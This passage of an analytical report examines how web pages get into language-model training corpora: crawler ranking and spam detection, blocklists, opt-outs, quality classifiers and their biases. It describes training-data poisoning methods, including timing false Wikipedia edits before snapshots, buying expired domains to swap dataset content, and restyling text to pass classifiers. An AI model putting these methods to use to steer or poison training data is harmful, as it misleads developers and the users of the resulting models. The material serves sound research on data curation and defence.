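According to Nagel, Common Crawl's crawler ran into a cluster of spam sites in October 2017 and fetched 56 million pages from 70,000 domains, 1.5% of that month's crawl. Links pointed to more spam, 320,000 domains in all with 2.5 billion subdomains. Common Crawl (2017) had announced that July that the crawler was picking up new addresses up to four links from the home pages of 50 million popular hosts. If the October crawl worked the same way, the cluster only had to be within four links of one of those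 pages to be found.

The cluster averaged 800 pages per domain, and the 2022 rules allowed 1,000 even for domains the crawler had never seen, so a limit on pages per domain would have removed little of it. Rank is barely an obstacle for someone with many pages and many domains. Under those rules, 70,000 unknown domains could have had up to 70 million addresses in total, provided the crawler found them and their scores passed the threshold.

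Nagel was relaxed about the spam itself, which he called part of the web. The subdomains were a bigger drain on resources, because the crawler has to look up each one's network address and fetch its robots.txt file, in which a site states what crawlers may visit. Common Crawl therefore limited the number of subdomains per domain and tried to detect and block the worst clusters.

The detection rule uses almost no examples of known spam. It treats a domain as suspicious if it ranks low in harmonic centrality and has too many outgoing links or subdomains for its rank. In one version, Nagel multiplied a domain's rank by its number of known subdomains. The top result on the 2021 graph was 6suqmv2.site, which ranked about 33.8 millionth and had 993,576 subdomains. Blogspot had over 5 million subdomains but ranked 24th, so its product was about 270,000 times smaller. Once the rule has found a few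 members of a cluster, Common Crawl can find the others by looking for a group of domains that all link to one another, directly or through other members.

Nagel reports that such simple rules work with little supervision, but the slides give no error rates for missed spam or blocked honest sites. The rule also depends on rank, so a cluster with one good link from the middle of the web might pass. And because it detects sites that branch excessively, it could miss coordinated sites that don't. Several hundred news sites under one operator, like those of the pro-Russian Pravda network, would have ordinary numbers of subdomains and might have ordinary numbers of links.

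The rule probably makes mistakes in the other direction too. A small, little-known blogging service that gives each user a subdomain has the same lopsided shape as a spam domain. Because the rule ignores content, it would penalize the users' accurate essays as well.

### What marketers have shown

Some of the search marketers in Burns's January article compare a client's harmonic centrality with its competitors', track it to see whether new links have helped, and judge possible sources of links by how close they are to the core of the web. Burns gives them the same advice as the worked example, that one link from a site deep in the core could help more than dozens from isolated sites. In June Common Crawl published a guide for the same readers. Its *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (2026) says the guide explains "why training-data inclusion behaves like a ranking factor".

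So Common Crawl is encouraging the people most likely to test how well the score resists manipulation. Harmonic centrality may have been clean in 2016 because nobody had a reason to manipulate it, but some people now do.

The published rules suggest that a higher rank lets a large site get more pages into the crawl. In one small example, Common Crawl charted its own website's history and found that the site's rank and number of fetched pages rose together towards the end. But the site became much more popular over that period, which could explain both increases. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that deliberately raised a site's rank and counted the pages the crawler then fetched.

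The connection between a site's rank and what models say is much weaker. Burns notes that Facebook, Google, YouTube and Wikipedia rank highest and are also among the sites that language models cite most, but thinks genuine authority is probably the main reason. Facebook fits poorly with the idea that training data is responsible, because it was asking Common Crawl's crawler not to visit when Baack studied the archive. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its crawls, because the crawler obeys such requests and avoids overloading servers.

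Burns also reports an analysis by Brie Moreau, another marketer, of more than 2 million citations in AI answers. A page ranked first on Google had a 46 to 48% chance of being cited, compared with 19 to 20% for a page ranked tenth. This difference is more likely to come from chatbots searching the web while answering than from their training data.

Metehan Yesilyurt, who built the free rank checker, acknowledged in BuzzStream's *What Does Common Crawl Mean for AI Citations?* that outsiders don't know whether the big AI companies still use Common Crawl.

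### Crawling by quality instead

Harmonic centrality is a poor guide to the pages that developers later keep. Ostendorff used the scores of ten quality and topic classifiers on about 3 million documents from one 2024 crawl, then simulated crawls that could fetch only a tenth of the pages. Visiting hosts in order of harmonic centrality collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as visiting them at random, depending on the classifier. A crawler given every host's quality in advance would have collected 4 to 8 times as many. Ordering by centrality also cut the number of top-level domains (endings such as .org or .au) in the crawl from 422 to 223.

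One alternative is to score pages during the crawl. *CRAW4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) proposed a crawler that fetches every page linked from the pages it has already chosen, scores each with the quality classifier behind DCLM-Baseline, and follows the links on the best ones next. This works partly because high-scoring pages tend to link to other high-scoring pages.

The Craw4LLM researchers simulated crawling on 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index, collecting 20 million pages with each method. They trained a small model on each collection and tested it on 23 tasks. The model trained on Craw4LLM's pages reached 95.3% of the score of a model trained on a sample of the best-rated tenth of the index. Random crawling reached 78.1%, and crawling the pages with the most incoming links reached 69.5%. When the link-based crawler collected twice as many pages and kept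 the better half, its result rose only to 83.3%. The researchers used incoming links as a stand-in for scores like PageRank and didn't test harmonic centrality directly.

With this design, somebody who wanted a page in the crawl would work on its text. A link from any page the crawler had already chosen would be enough to get the page scored, and its own score would then decide whether it got in. Using the classifier in the crawler would also exclude low-scoring pages for everyone. Today, a page that one developer's classifier scores badly is still in Common Crawl's archive, where a developer with different criteria can find it. The simulation can't show how well the method would resist manipulation, because the search engine had presumably already removed much of the spam from its index.

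Ostendorff proposes that the crawler fetch and score three pages from each host, then fully crawl the hosts whose samples scored best. A small sample is informative because between 43% and 62% of the variation in classifier scores was between hosts rather than between pages on the same host. The quality of the three sampled pages had a correlation of 0.53 with that of the host's other pages. At small budgets, this method collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth, but the advantage fell to 1.7 times as the budget grew. Crawling hosts with high harmonic centrality more deeply barely improved on equal depth.

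Ostendorff also checked the real crawl and found, across 5.7 million hosts, almost no relation between the share of a host's known pages that Common Crawl had fetched and the quality of those pages (a correlation of −0.08). Ostendorff estimates that each crawl leaves tens of millions of good pages unfetched, many of them on the sites of national and regional newspapers and in scholarly archives. The estimate assumes that the unfetched pages are as good as the fetched ones from the same host.

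Setting a site's crawl depth by the quality of a sample of its pages, rather than by links, would be fairer to publishers of sound material. An archive of careful reports with few links to it would get a deep crawl because its own pages are good. But publishers could then manipulate the sample, since three strong pages could bring in thousands of mediocre ones. Random sampling would make this harder, because a site would have to improve its typical page. Classifiers trained on English also differ widely in how they score sites in other languages, so the crawl's mix of languages would depend on the choice of classifier.

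All of Ostendorff's tests used pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so they did not test how to find new sites. A live crawler would also have to choose which hosts to sample. Subdomains cost almost nothing to create, and sampling three pages from each of the 2.5 billion subdomains in the 2017 cluster would take 7.5 billion fetches, more than three times the 2.16 billion pages that Common Crawl collected in October 2026. The crawler would therefore still need to limit how many hosts it sampled per domain, and the obvious basis for that limit is links, which Common Crawl uses now. How much more it fetched would then depend on the sampled pages.

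## Does a site's reputation count after the crawl, and can it be bought or borrowed?

Once Common Crawl has fetched the engineer's essay, the links to her site matter much less. But curators can still consider which site a page came from, and some do so before any program analyzes the text.

The simplest way to use a site's reputation after the crawl is a blocklist. *FLUX* (2026), a report on a pipeline for cleaning Common Crawl, describes checking each page's domain against the UT1 list, a directory of undesirable domains published by the University of Toulouse Capitole. A match in any category rejects the page. Three further filters look for forbidden words in the page's address. One of them matches even inside longer words, so if its list included "sex", it would reject any address containing "middlesex". On a sample from one 2025 crawl, the domain list removed 0.26% of the text and the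 word filters another 0.08%. For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute used lists of banned words from two earlier corpora, which removed roughly 1% of the pages.

Blocklists therefore hardly change the size of a corpus, but they remove every page of a listed site, however good. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German-first model for phones, names adult content, advertising, malware, phishing and fake news among the UT1 list's categories. Fake news is a judgement about accuracy, but the list applies it to whole domains, so an accurate article on a listed site is removed too.

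Curators can also use a language model to judge sites. In *Data Scout* (2026), a method for collecting web pages on chosen topics, a model sorts domains into five classes (OK, copyright-heavy, adult, spam and social media) before the crawler visits them. The prompt lists only the domains, five at a time, so the classifications presumably depend on what the model learned about those sites in training. The program stores each classification and reuses it. A site's reputation in one model's corpus could therefore affect whether it gets into another's. The engineer's site would probably pass, because "OK" requires only that a site has no obvious paywall or adult content and isn't known for spam.

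### Preferred sources

Some sources are added to the training mixture as separate datasets, so their documents don't have to compete with the rest of the web for a place. Wikipedia made up over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, a 2018 Google model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much larger open corpus, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes removing web pages from sites that the corpus already included as separate datasets, such as a philosophy archive and a French collection of theses.

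Anyone can try to borrow Wikipedia's standing by editing it. Carlini and colleagues showed that the site archives its articles in a predictable order, so a false edit made just before an article is archived could stay in the snapshot even if editors reverted it minutes later. Accurate additions don't need this timing. If the engineer's friends add a well-sourced paragraph on dam removal and the editors accept it, every later snapshot will include it. But the editors decide what stays, and they can remove even a true paragraph if it gives one side too much space.

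How much any of this matters in commercial models is unknown, because their developers don't publish their domain lists or source weights. Even a fairly open report can be vague. Reflection AI says that its 245 billion raw pages came from third-party providers and "a high-value subset of Common Crawl", but a publisher can't tell from this whether its own site counts as high-value.

### Choosing pages by their place in the link graph

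A curator could also use links a second time, after the crawl. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, tested this on a cleaned sample of Common Crawl. They took a graph of 13.9 million hosts and 439.6 million links, scored each host by its position, and gave every page its host's score. Their best results came from betweenness centrality:

B(v) = sum, over all pairs of other hosts s and t, of σ(s, t | v) ÷ σ(s, t)

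Here σ(s, t) is the number of shortest routes from s to t, and σ(s, t | v) is the number of those that pass through v. Hosts that connect distant parts of the web, such as Google and YouTube, score high. The other measure, Katz centrality, counts routes of every length that lead to a host and gives longer ones less weight.

The researchers then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each, changing only how they chose the pages, and tested the models on 23 tasks.

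| Pages chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 39.8% |
| Highest by a stand-in for PageRank | 39.6% |
| Most central only (Katz) | 39.2% |
| Least central only (Katz) | 40.5% |
| Half most central, half least central (betweenness) | 41.4% |
| Highest by a quality classifier | 42.3% |
| Half and half, combined with the quality classifier | 43.8% |

Used alone, peripheral sites were slightly more useful than central ones. They raised scores on science and factual knowledge by 1.1 to 1.2 points over random selection, while central sites left those scores about the same. Sites ranked as central by the Katz measure helped most with symbolic reasoning (1.4 points), but peripheral sites did nearly as well (1.2), and the central sites lowered reading comprehension scores by 2.4 points.

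Differences of a point may be partly due to chance. Badoni and colleagues picked the best mixtures using the same 23 tasks they report, and the results don't change smoothly with the proportions. With the Katz measure, a mixture that was one-quarter central scored 39.5%, lower than either the purely peripheral selection or an even split. At 412 million parameters, the best mixture beat random selection by only 0.1 points. The gain from adding graph position to a quality score is better supported, because all 18 combinations they report beat the quality score alone, by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

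If curators adopted the half-and-half mixture, it would favor the most and least connected sites over those in between. The engineer's obscure site would do well, while a moderately well-known river charity might do worse and could hurt its chances by gaining a few more links. In the crawl, by contrast, a higher rank raises the limit on a site's pages. A coordinated actor with a thousand accurate articles would do better to spread them over many little-known hosts than to build up one respectable site, as long as Common Crawl still fetched them. Obscure hosts are easy to create because the graph counts subdomains as separate hosts. Outsiders can also get into the central half, since a post on YouTube or LinkedIn gets the platform's score. In the best-scoring version of the mixture, a page would still need a good quality score.

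### Names for sale

When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, somebody else can register it. Carlini and colleagues studied this problem in ten datasets, most of them made up of captioned images. The maintainers of these datasets publish a list of addresses, and each user downloads the images, sometimes years later. Anyone who has bought an expired domain by then can put something else at the old address.

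In August 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each dataset. Less than $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01%, which had been enough to plant specific errors in earlier experiments. The researchers bought a few of the domains and served no images from them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have altered. They also checked two datasets for signs that someone had already done this and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a reseller showing advertisements.

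After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted checks based on hashes, short fingerprints that let a downloader reject a file that has changed. But three datasets published in 2023 or later still had no such checks, and between 0.09% and 0.24% of their data was on expired domains. Hash checks would also reject any changed page, whether the change corrected it or made it false.

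Text corpora are less exposed, because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves and a new owner can't rewrite an old capture. The risk is greater for a corpus rebuilt from a list of addresses. Anyone who refetched WebText's Reddit links today would get whatever the domains' current owners publish. A purchase could also affect future crawls. If the river charity closed and the engineer's friends bought its domain, other sites' old links would still point there, so the essay would start with the charity's rank. The essay could be entirely true, but the people who made those links were recommending the charity. A buyer can also inherit a bad reputation, because a blocklist entry stays with the domain.

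Established sites can also be bought before their domains expire. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported in September that a company called Brown Brothers Media buys established online publications, on subjects such as space travel and parenting, and fills them with many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. The company has put its traffic at more than 50 million page views a month. The investigation found fake writers and plagiarism, so this isn't a case of steering with truthful content, but it does show that a publication's name can be sold separately from the people who earned its reputation. A curator who approved such a site before the sale would keep approving it until someone looked again, whether or not the buyer was honest.

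### When reputable sites leave

The mixture can also shift without any manipulation, because Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, stays away from sites whose robots.txt files bar it. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the 6,368 sites in the top 10,000 with readable robots.txt files bar CCBot. Ordinary sites opt out far less often. Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in five central European countries and found that between 0.7% (Germany) and 3.8% (the Czech Republic) signalled that they didn't want AI companies to train on their content. Popular sites were 3.6 to 13 times as likely as others to do so.

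Reputable news sites block CCBot far more often than misinformation sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news outlets. In May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file barred CCBot, compared with 3.1% of the misinformation sites. If the two groups were otherwise equally likely to enter a crawl, their keep rates would be about 52% and 97%. By the earlier formula, the odds of getting a page from a misinformation site would rise by a factor of 1.9, and a pool that was 50% misinformation would become 65% misinformation.

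That is probably too high. Some sites refuse a crawler's requests whatever their robots.txt file says, and both groups refused Anthropic's ClaudeBot about equally often (24.8% and 25.6%). The comparison is also about sites with poor records of accuracy, while steering as defined here uses true pages. Figures on partisan sites are closer to steering. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that among sites whose links Democrats and Republicans shared about equally, 18.5% blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with about 7% of sites at either partisan end. These rates would multiply the odds of a partisan site by only about 1.14.

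Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 parts of FineWeb, an English corpus that Hugging Face made from Common Crawl. The share of tokens from outlets rated highly for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share from partisan sites rose by 12% in one comparison and by around 50% in another that used different periods, so the increase is better supported than its size. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused either change. The share of text that a classifier rated as educational rose slightly over the same years.

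Opt-outs have less effect on corpora that include many years of crawls, because Common Crawl applies them only when it fetches a page. More than 20% of the pre-2024 tokens in FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, came from domains that now bar CCBot from those pages. A corpus like Olmo 3's, which draws on archives back to 2013, can therefore include years of a newspaper's reporting but almost nothing from after it opted out. If the vote on the engineer's dam took place this year, the model might learn about it mainly from sites that still allowed the crawler.

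Some curators also apply opt-outs to text crawled before a site opted out. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model, removed every past capture of sites that now block popular AI crawlers. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) did the same to FineWeb-Edu, which removed 8% of its tokens (words or word pieces). The mix of topics and formats changed little, with somewhat less news and science and more personal blogs. Some text from the blocked sites survived because other sites had republished it. The share of documents containing a 50-token passage that matched New York Times text fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. An essay that appears both in a national newspaper and on an open site can therefore still get in after the newspaper opts out.

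The makers of the Lucie corpus also dropped sites that had no robots.txt file at all. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that about 44% of the million most visited sites had none. The engineer may never have heard of the file, so her site would probably be dropped too.

Many owners don't make this choice themselves. Lawenda traced 78% of the Czech opt-outs to default settings, nearly all of them from one online-shop platform, Shoptet, which seems to have added the signal to its customers' sites in a single release in August or September 2026. The signal is a request that AI companies not train on a page. It doesn't block crawlers, so its effect depends on whether curators look for it. Cloudflare, a company that many sites use to deliver their pages, offers an optional robots.txt file that does bar CCBot. Of the 47 sites using that file in a random Slovak sample, 46 were missing from Common Crawl's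 list of recorded domains. One company's settings can therefore remove accurate pages on a much larger scale than the engineer's friends could promote theirs.

Publishers also have reasons to let crawlers back in. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about 75% of leading newspaper sites had blocked AI crawlers from mid-2023 on, and estimated that blocking reduced their weekly visits by about 7% within six weeks. Some lifted their blocks in 2024. More recently, however, publishers have been restricting access. In June 2026, Southern (2026), in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, reported that Reuters and Time now block AI bots unless they have approved them. In November, Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reported a similar move by the Journal. American publishers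 have also told Common Crawl to delete its archive of their work, according to Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*. If Common Crawl complied, their older reporting would also disappear from future corpora.

A developer may still have text from a site that blocks crawlers. In 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, Le Monde and several other papers barred most AI crawlers but admitted OpenAI's. The researchers attributed this exception to licensing agreements. OpenAI may therefore have more reputable journalism to train on than a developer who relies on Common Crawl. Outsiders can read a newspaper's robots.txt file, but they can't see how much of the paper's text a company trains on or how often it repeats that text in training.

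## How do learned quality classifiers score a page, and what do they favour?

Once the engineer's essay has passed the rules and the removal of copies, whether it enters most open corpora depends on its score from a quality classifier. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe. The developer picks examples of good text, called the reference set here, and samples an equal number of ordinary web pages. A program converts each document into a list of numbers, and a small model learns from those numbers to tell the two groups apart. The developer then runs the model over the whole pool and keeps the highest-scoring pages.

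The ordinary pages serve as the bad examples because they came from the web. Nobody checks whether they are bad, so the engineer's own essay could be among them.

### Two ways to compute a score

The cheaper kind of classifier uses fastText, an open-source program that researchers at Facebook released in 2016. During training, fastText learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each word and for each short run of words, called an n-gram. To score a page, it averages the vectors of everything on the page and puts the average, v, through a logistic function:

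score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · v + b))

Here w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The score is always between 0 and 1. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) gives typical settings for classifiers that pick out mathematics and code: vectors of 128 numbers, runs of up to four words, and half a million examples for each class.

The score comes from an average, so the order of the engineer's paragraphs barely affects it. Changing "the dam is safe" to "the dam is not safe" reverses the essay's claim but hardly moves the score, because it adds only one word and a few n-grams to perhaps a thousand words.

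The other kind of classifier uses an embedding model, a neural network that reads words in context and gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. Hugging Face built the FineWeb-Edu classifier this way. It had a language model, Llama 3, rate a sample of web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia followed the same design in *Nemotron-CC*. They had two other language models rate the same 460,000 pages, then fitted a linear regression on top of a ready-made embedding model, which they left unchanged.

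A classifier like this is more sensitive to meaning than fastText, and a language model rating the page may well mark it down for obvious errors. But the small classifier only learns which kinds of page tend to get high ratings, so it can't check whether the engineer's flow figures are right.

### Which text developers hold up as good

For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as its reference set. Meta's first LLaMA model relied on pages that Wikipedia cites. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the project that produced DCLM-Baseline, instead used OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers for training chat assistants, and r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the DCLM researchers paired each ELI5 question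 with its top answers by karma.

The DCLM researchers chose these sources by training models with 7 billion parameters on the top 10% of web text as ranked by different classifiers. The new reference set gave a score of 41.0 on the project's main group of tests, compared with 37.5 for an imitation of GPT-3's mixture and 35.7 for Wikipedia alone. Keeping the top 15% lowered the score to 39.8, and keeping the top 20% lowered it to 38.7. In a separate comparison with smaller models, fastText filtering raised the score from 27.5 to 30.2, while keeping the top fifth of pages by PageRank lowered it to 26.1.

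| Model or corpus | Examples of good text | What stays in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Reddit-linked pages, books, Wikipedia | No fixed cutoff: a random draw that favours high scores |
| LLaMA (2023) | Pages that Wikipedia cites | Pages the classifier takes for cited ones |
| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | OpenHermes 2.5 and top ELI5 answers | Top 10% |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Pages that Llama 3 rated highly as educational | Scores of 3 or more, about 8% of tokens |
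| Nemotron-CC (2024) | DCLM's examples, plus the ratings of two language models | About 25% of tokens rated high |
| Dolma 3 (2025), the corpus for Olmo 3 | DCLM's examples, plus chatbot conversations | Top 60% of each topic eligible, about a third of documents used |

Su and colleagues combined classifiers because each one alone found so little good text. They sorted pages into twenty tiers by each of three classifiers and kept each page's best tier, so a page needs to do well on only one classifier. This raised the share of tokens rated high to 25%, compared with between 9% and 14% for the single classifiers, and the resulting model did about as well on tests or slightly better.

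A high score in this pipeline also exempts a page from the rule-based filters. Su and colleagues found that those rules removed 18.1% of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored highly, so they stopped applying them to high-scoring pages. The resulting model scored 57.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 54.1% when the rules covered every page. Its average on the other tests hardly changed. If the engineer's essay scored well with its flow tables included, the tables would no longer get it thrown out.

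### How Dolma 3 uses the scores

The Allen Institute's classifier is a fastText model. According to *Olmo 3*, its good examples are DCLM's two sources plus UltraChat, a set of machine-generated conversations, and WildChat, a million logged conversations between people and ChatGPT.

Because the Allen Institute ranks pages within topics, a page can get in with a score that would be too low in another topic. The bottom 40% of every topic drops out, and the number of copies of each remaining page follows a curve:

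copies = C × (x − 0.4)^p × e^(λ(x − 0.4))

Here x is the page's rank within its topic, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The Allen Institute picks C, p and λ separately for each topic, so that the topic supplies the right number of tokens and pages in the top tier appear no more than seven times. A page just above the cutoff gets close to zero copies, meaning in practice that it has a small chance of being used once.

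The simplest such curve is a straight line (p = 1, λ = 0). At the average rate for Dolma 3's web text, about 0.55 copies per token in the pool, a page ranked in the middle of its topic would have about a 31% chance of being used, while a page in the top twentieth would appear 1.8 times on average. A group that moved all its pages from the middle to the top twentieth would therefore gain a ratio of almost 6 in the earlier formula for odds, even though the system discards only 40% outright. The real curves probably differ more between top and middle, because the Allen Institute used fewer distinct documents than a straight line would give.

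A page's topic label also affects its selection. The program that assigns the label agreed with the reference labels for 76% of test pages, so nearly a quarter of pages compete in the wrong topic. The engineer's essay might be filed under politics, science or industry. Since the mixture favours science, the essay could end up with more copies if it is filed there than under politics.

### Why filtered text can beat the reference set

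Developers often explain filtering as a way of finding more text like the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues argue that it works differently. If the classifier is as accurate as possible, a page's score is

score = G ÷ (G + W)

where G is how common such a page is in the reference set and W is how common it is on the ordinary web. Suppose that one kind of page makes up 10 in a million of the reference set and 10 in a million of the web. It scores 0.5. Another kind makes up only 2 in a million of the reference set but 1 in a million of the web, and it scores 0.67. The second kind ranks higher although the reference set has five times as much of the first. So a page can lose points for looking like the rest of the web, however much it also looks like the good examples.

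The researchers tested this by training small models on text filtered more and more strictly. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally improved. But with most reference sets, strict filtering made the models worse at predicting the reference set itself. When one reference set was split into ten parts by score, stricter filtering made the models steadily better at predicting the top part and much worse at predicting the bottom part, which looked most like ordinary web text. In effect, the filter had discarded the lower-scoring good examples too.

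They then asked whether a developer with unlimited good text should simply train on it. They built a large reference set from the top 20% of a web corpus, trained a new classifier on that set, and used it to select the top 1% of the corpus. A model trained on the reference set answered 50.1% of test questions correctly, compared with 53.8% for a model trained on the newly filtered text. The result is narrow because the reference set was itself filtered web text rather than textbooks or encyclopedias, and the second selection was much stricter than the first.

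Nait Saada and colleagues conclude from a further experiment that classifier scores mostly reflect similarity of style or subject rather than general quality. If a score measured general quality, a model trained on high-scoring pages should predict lower-scoring pages better than a model trained on the lower-scoring pages themselves. The researchers found roughly this pattern when they made text worse by shuffling its words, but not with classifier scores. By this measure, pages with middling scores did better than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%.

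Su and colleagues found that models trained on the top 5% of pages scored far higher on standard tests than models trained on any other tier, while models trained on the next seven tiers scored nearly the same as each other. Both results can be true, because the other study measured how well models predict web text, while Su and colleagues measured how well they answer exam questions. Developers mostly choose filters by the resulting models' exam scores. Nait Saada and colleagues got their best ARC-Easy results by using the ARC-Easy questions as the reference set.

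### What raises a score

The DCLM classifier is public, so researchers can see which words move its score. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words with the strongest positive influence, including "Why", "Answer:", "Additionally", "assistant.", "Generate", "ELI5" and "AI". Most of them come from the two sources. Reddit users write "Edit:", also on the list, when they change a post, and people begin chatbot requests with "Generate" or "Write".

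So a page written as a question and answer has an advantage over one that states the same facts as a report. Chatbot-written pages probably have an advantage too, because much of the reference set is machine-written, and Dolma 3 added more such text. The list of words is only indirect evidence of this, and a direct test would compare the scores of human-written and machine-written pages on the same subjects.

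News may score worse. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found some pages that a similar filter had scored oddly, and suggested that news-style writing is common among the ordinary web pages but nearly absent from the question-and-answer sources. That would lower its score under the formula above. The effect can't be overwhelming, because Su and colleagues found thousands of pages from the Wall Street Journal, the Atlantic and HuffPost among those the DCLM classifier rated highly in one 2021 crawl.

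A page's score depends heavily on the classifier. In the same crawl, only 10.1% of the documents rated highly by either the DCLM or the FineWeb-Edu classifier were rated highly by both. Dictionaries, Britannica, NASA and the National Institutes of Health were among the most frequent sites in the pages FineWeb-Edu favoured. The pages DCLM favoured included more from LiveJournal, the film database IMDb and a fan fiction site. The counts partly reflect the size of each site, but the two lists of the top thousand domains shared only 368 domains. The engineer's essay might score well as an educational text and badly as an informal answer, or the reverse.

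Length can affect a page's score by accident. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier based on OpenOrca, another collection of instructions and answers, scored shorter pages higher because OpenOrca's texts are short. The bias went away only when they used equally short web pages as the ordinary examples. It never appeared with a different reference set.

How hard the cutoff is to reach also depends on how ordinary pages score. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that scores cluster near zero, with relatively few higher ones. A page may therefore reach the top 10% or 20% with little resemblance to the reference set, as long as it resembles the set slightly more than most pages do.

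### Whose writing the GPT-3 filter preferred

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description, using public substitutes for its reference set, and ran it on 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers are useful for this because the writers do much the same job everywhere but live in different places, which the census describes in detail.

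Articles from urban, wealthier and better-educated areas scored higher on average, as did articles from larger schools. The researchers estimated each effect with the others held constant. A school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 percentage points below one in an entirely urban county. Doubling local home values was associated with a 1-point increase, as was a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees. These effects are modest, and together the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The sample also left out schools without a suitable website. But when a filter runs over billions of pages, even small average differences remove a lot of text.

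Subject and style mattered more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling the length of a piece raised it by 9. The engineer lives in a small town and might write about "my thirty years on the river", so this filter would have given her a lower score for style and perhaps for place, though a long essay on a political question would have made up for it.

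These figures describe a filter from 2020. Reddit explanations are full of "I" and "you", so the newer reference sets may well have removed or reversed the penalty for those words. They could also have introduced new preferences, for instance against regional dialects that rarely appear in chatbot answers. Repeating the school newspaper study with the DCLM or Dolma 3 classifier, both of which are public, would show whether either has happened.

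### Truth, balance and independence

Anyone trying to steer a corpus needs pages that resemble the reference set and differ from the ordinary web. Accuracy in itself does little to raise a page's score. Gururangan and colleagues scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets with good records for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets with poor ones, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. With that many articles, the test would probably have detected any large difference. The filter was not much better at judging the quality of writing. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on which question the student answered.

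A truthful campaign therefore isn't penalised for its honesty, but it can't count on the classifier to score it above a dishonest one written in the same style.

The classifier can't balance viewpoints because it scores one page at a time. Two essays in the same style, one for removing the dam and one for keeping it, would get nearly the same score. But if one side's supporters write clear explanations and the other side's write short angry posts, the first side's pages will score higher, whatever the merits of its case. Ranking pages within each topic doesn't correct this, because most of these pages would be ranked together under politics.

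If many developers use the same classifier, a group whose usual style happens to suit it could gain an advantage in several corpora at once. Su and colleagues combined the DCLM score with two others, and Reflection AI lists it among the quality signals for its November 2026 pipeline, along with separate scores for code, mathematics and science.

The score also does not reflect who wrote a page or how many other pages the same people wrote. If a ministry's press office wrote four hundred accurate, clear articles for four hundred sites, the classifier would score them as if four hundred unconnected authors had written them.

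## Can a page's quality score be raised without changing its facts?

If a quality score depends mainly on style and subject, an author should be able to raise it by changing only the style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) ran the closest direct test of this in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia articles. They told it to keep every fact, date and name, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the two Nemotron-CC classifiers, which learned from ratings by the language models Mixtral and Nemotron. All three scores run roughly from 0 to 5.

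| Classifier | Average score before | Average score after | Low-scoring documents that then passed a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC (Mixtral ratings) | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC (Nemotron ratings) | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column covers documents that originally scored 2 or worse. The 6% for FineWeb-Edu comes from the body of the paper. The abstract gives about 7%, perhaps because that figure includes documents that started between 2 and 3. All three classifiers use the same embedding model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated classifiers would be.

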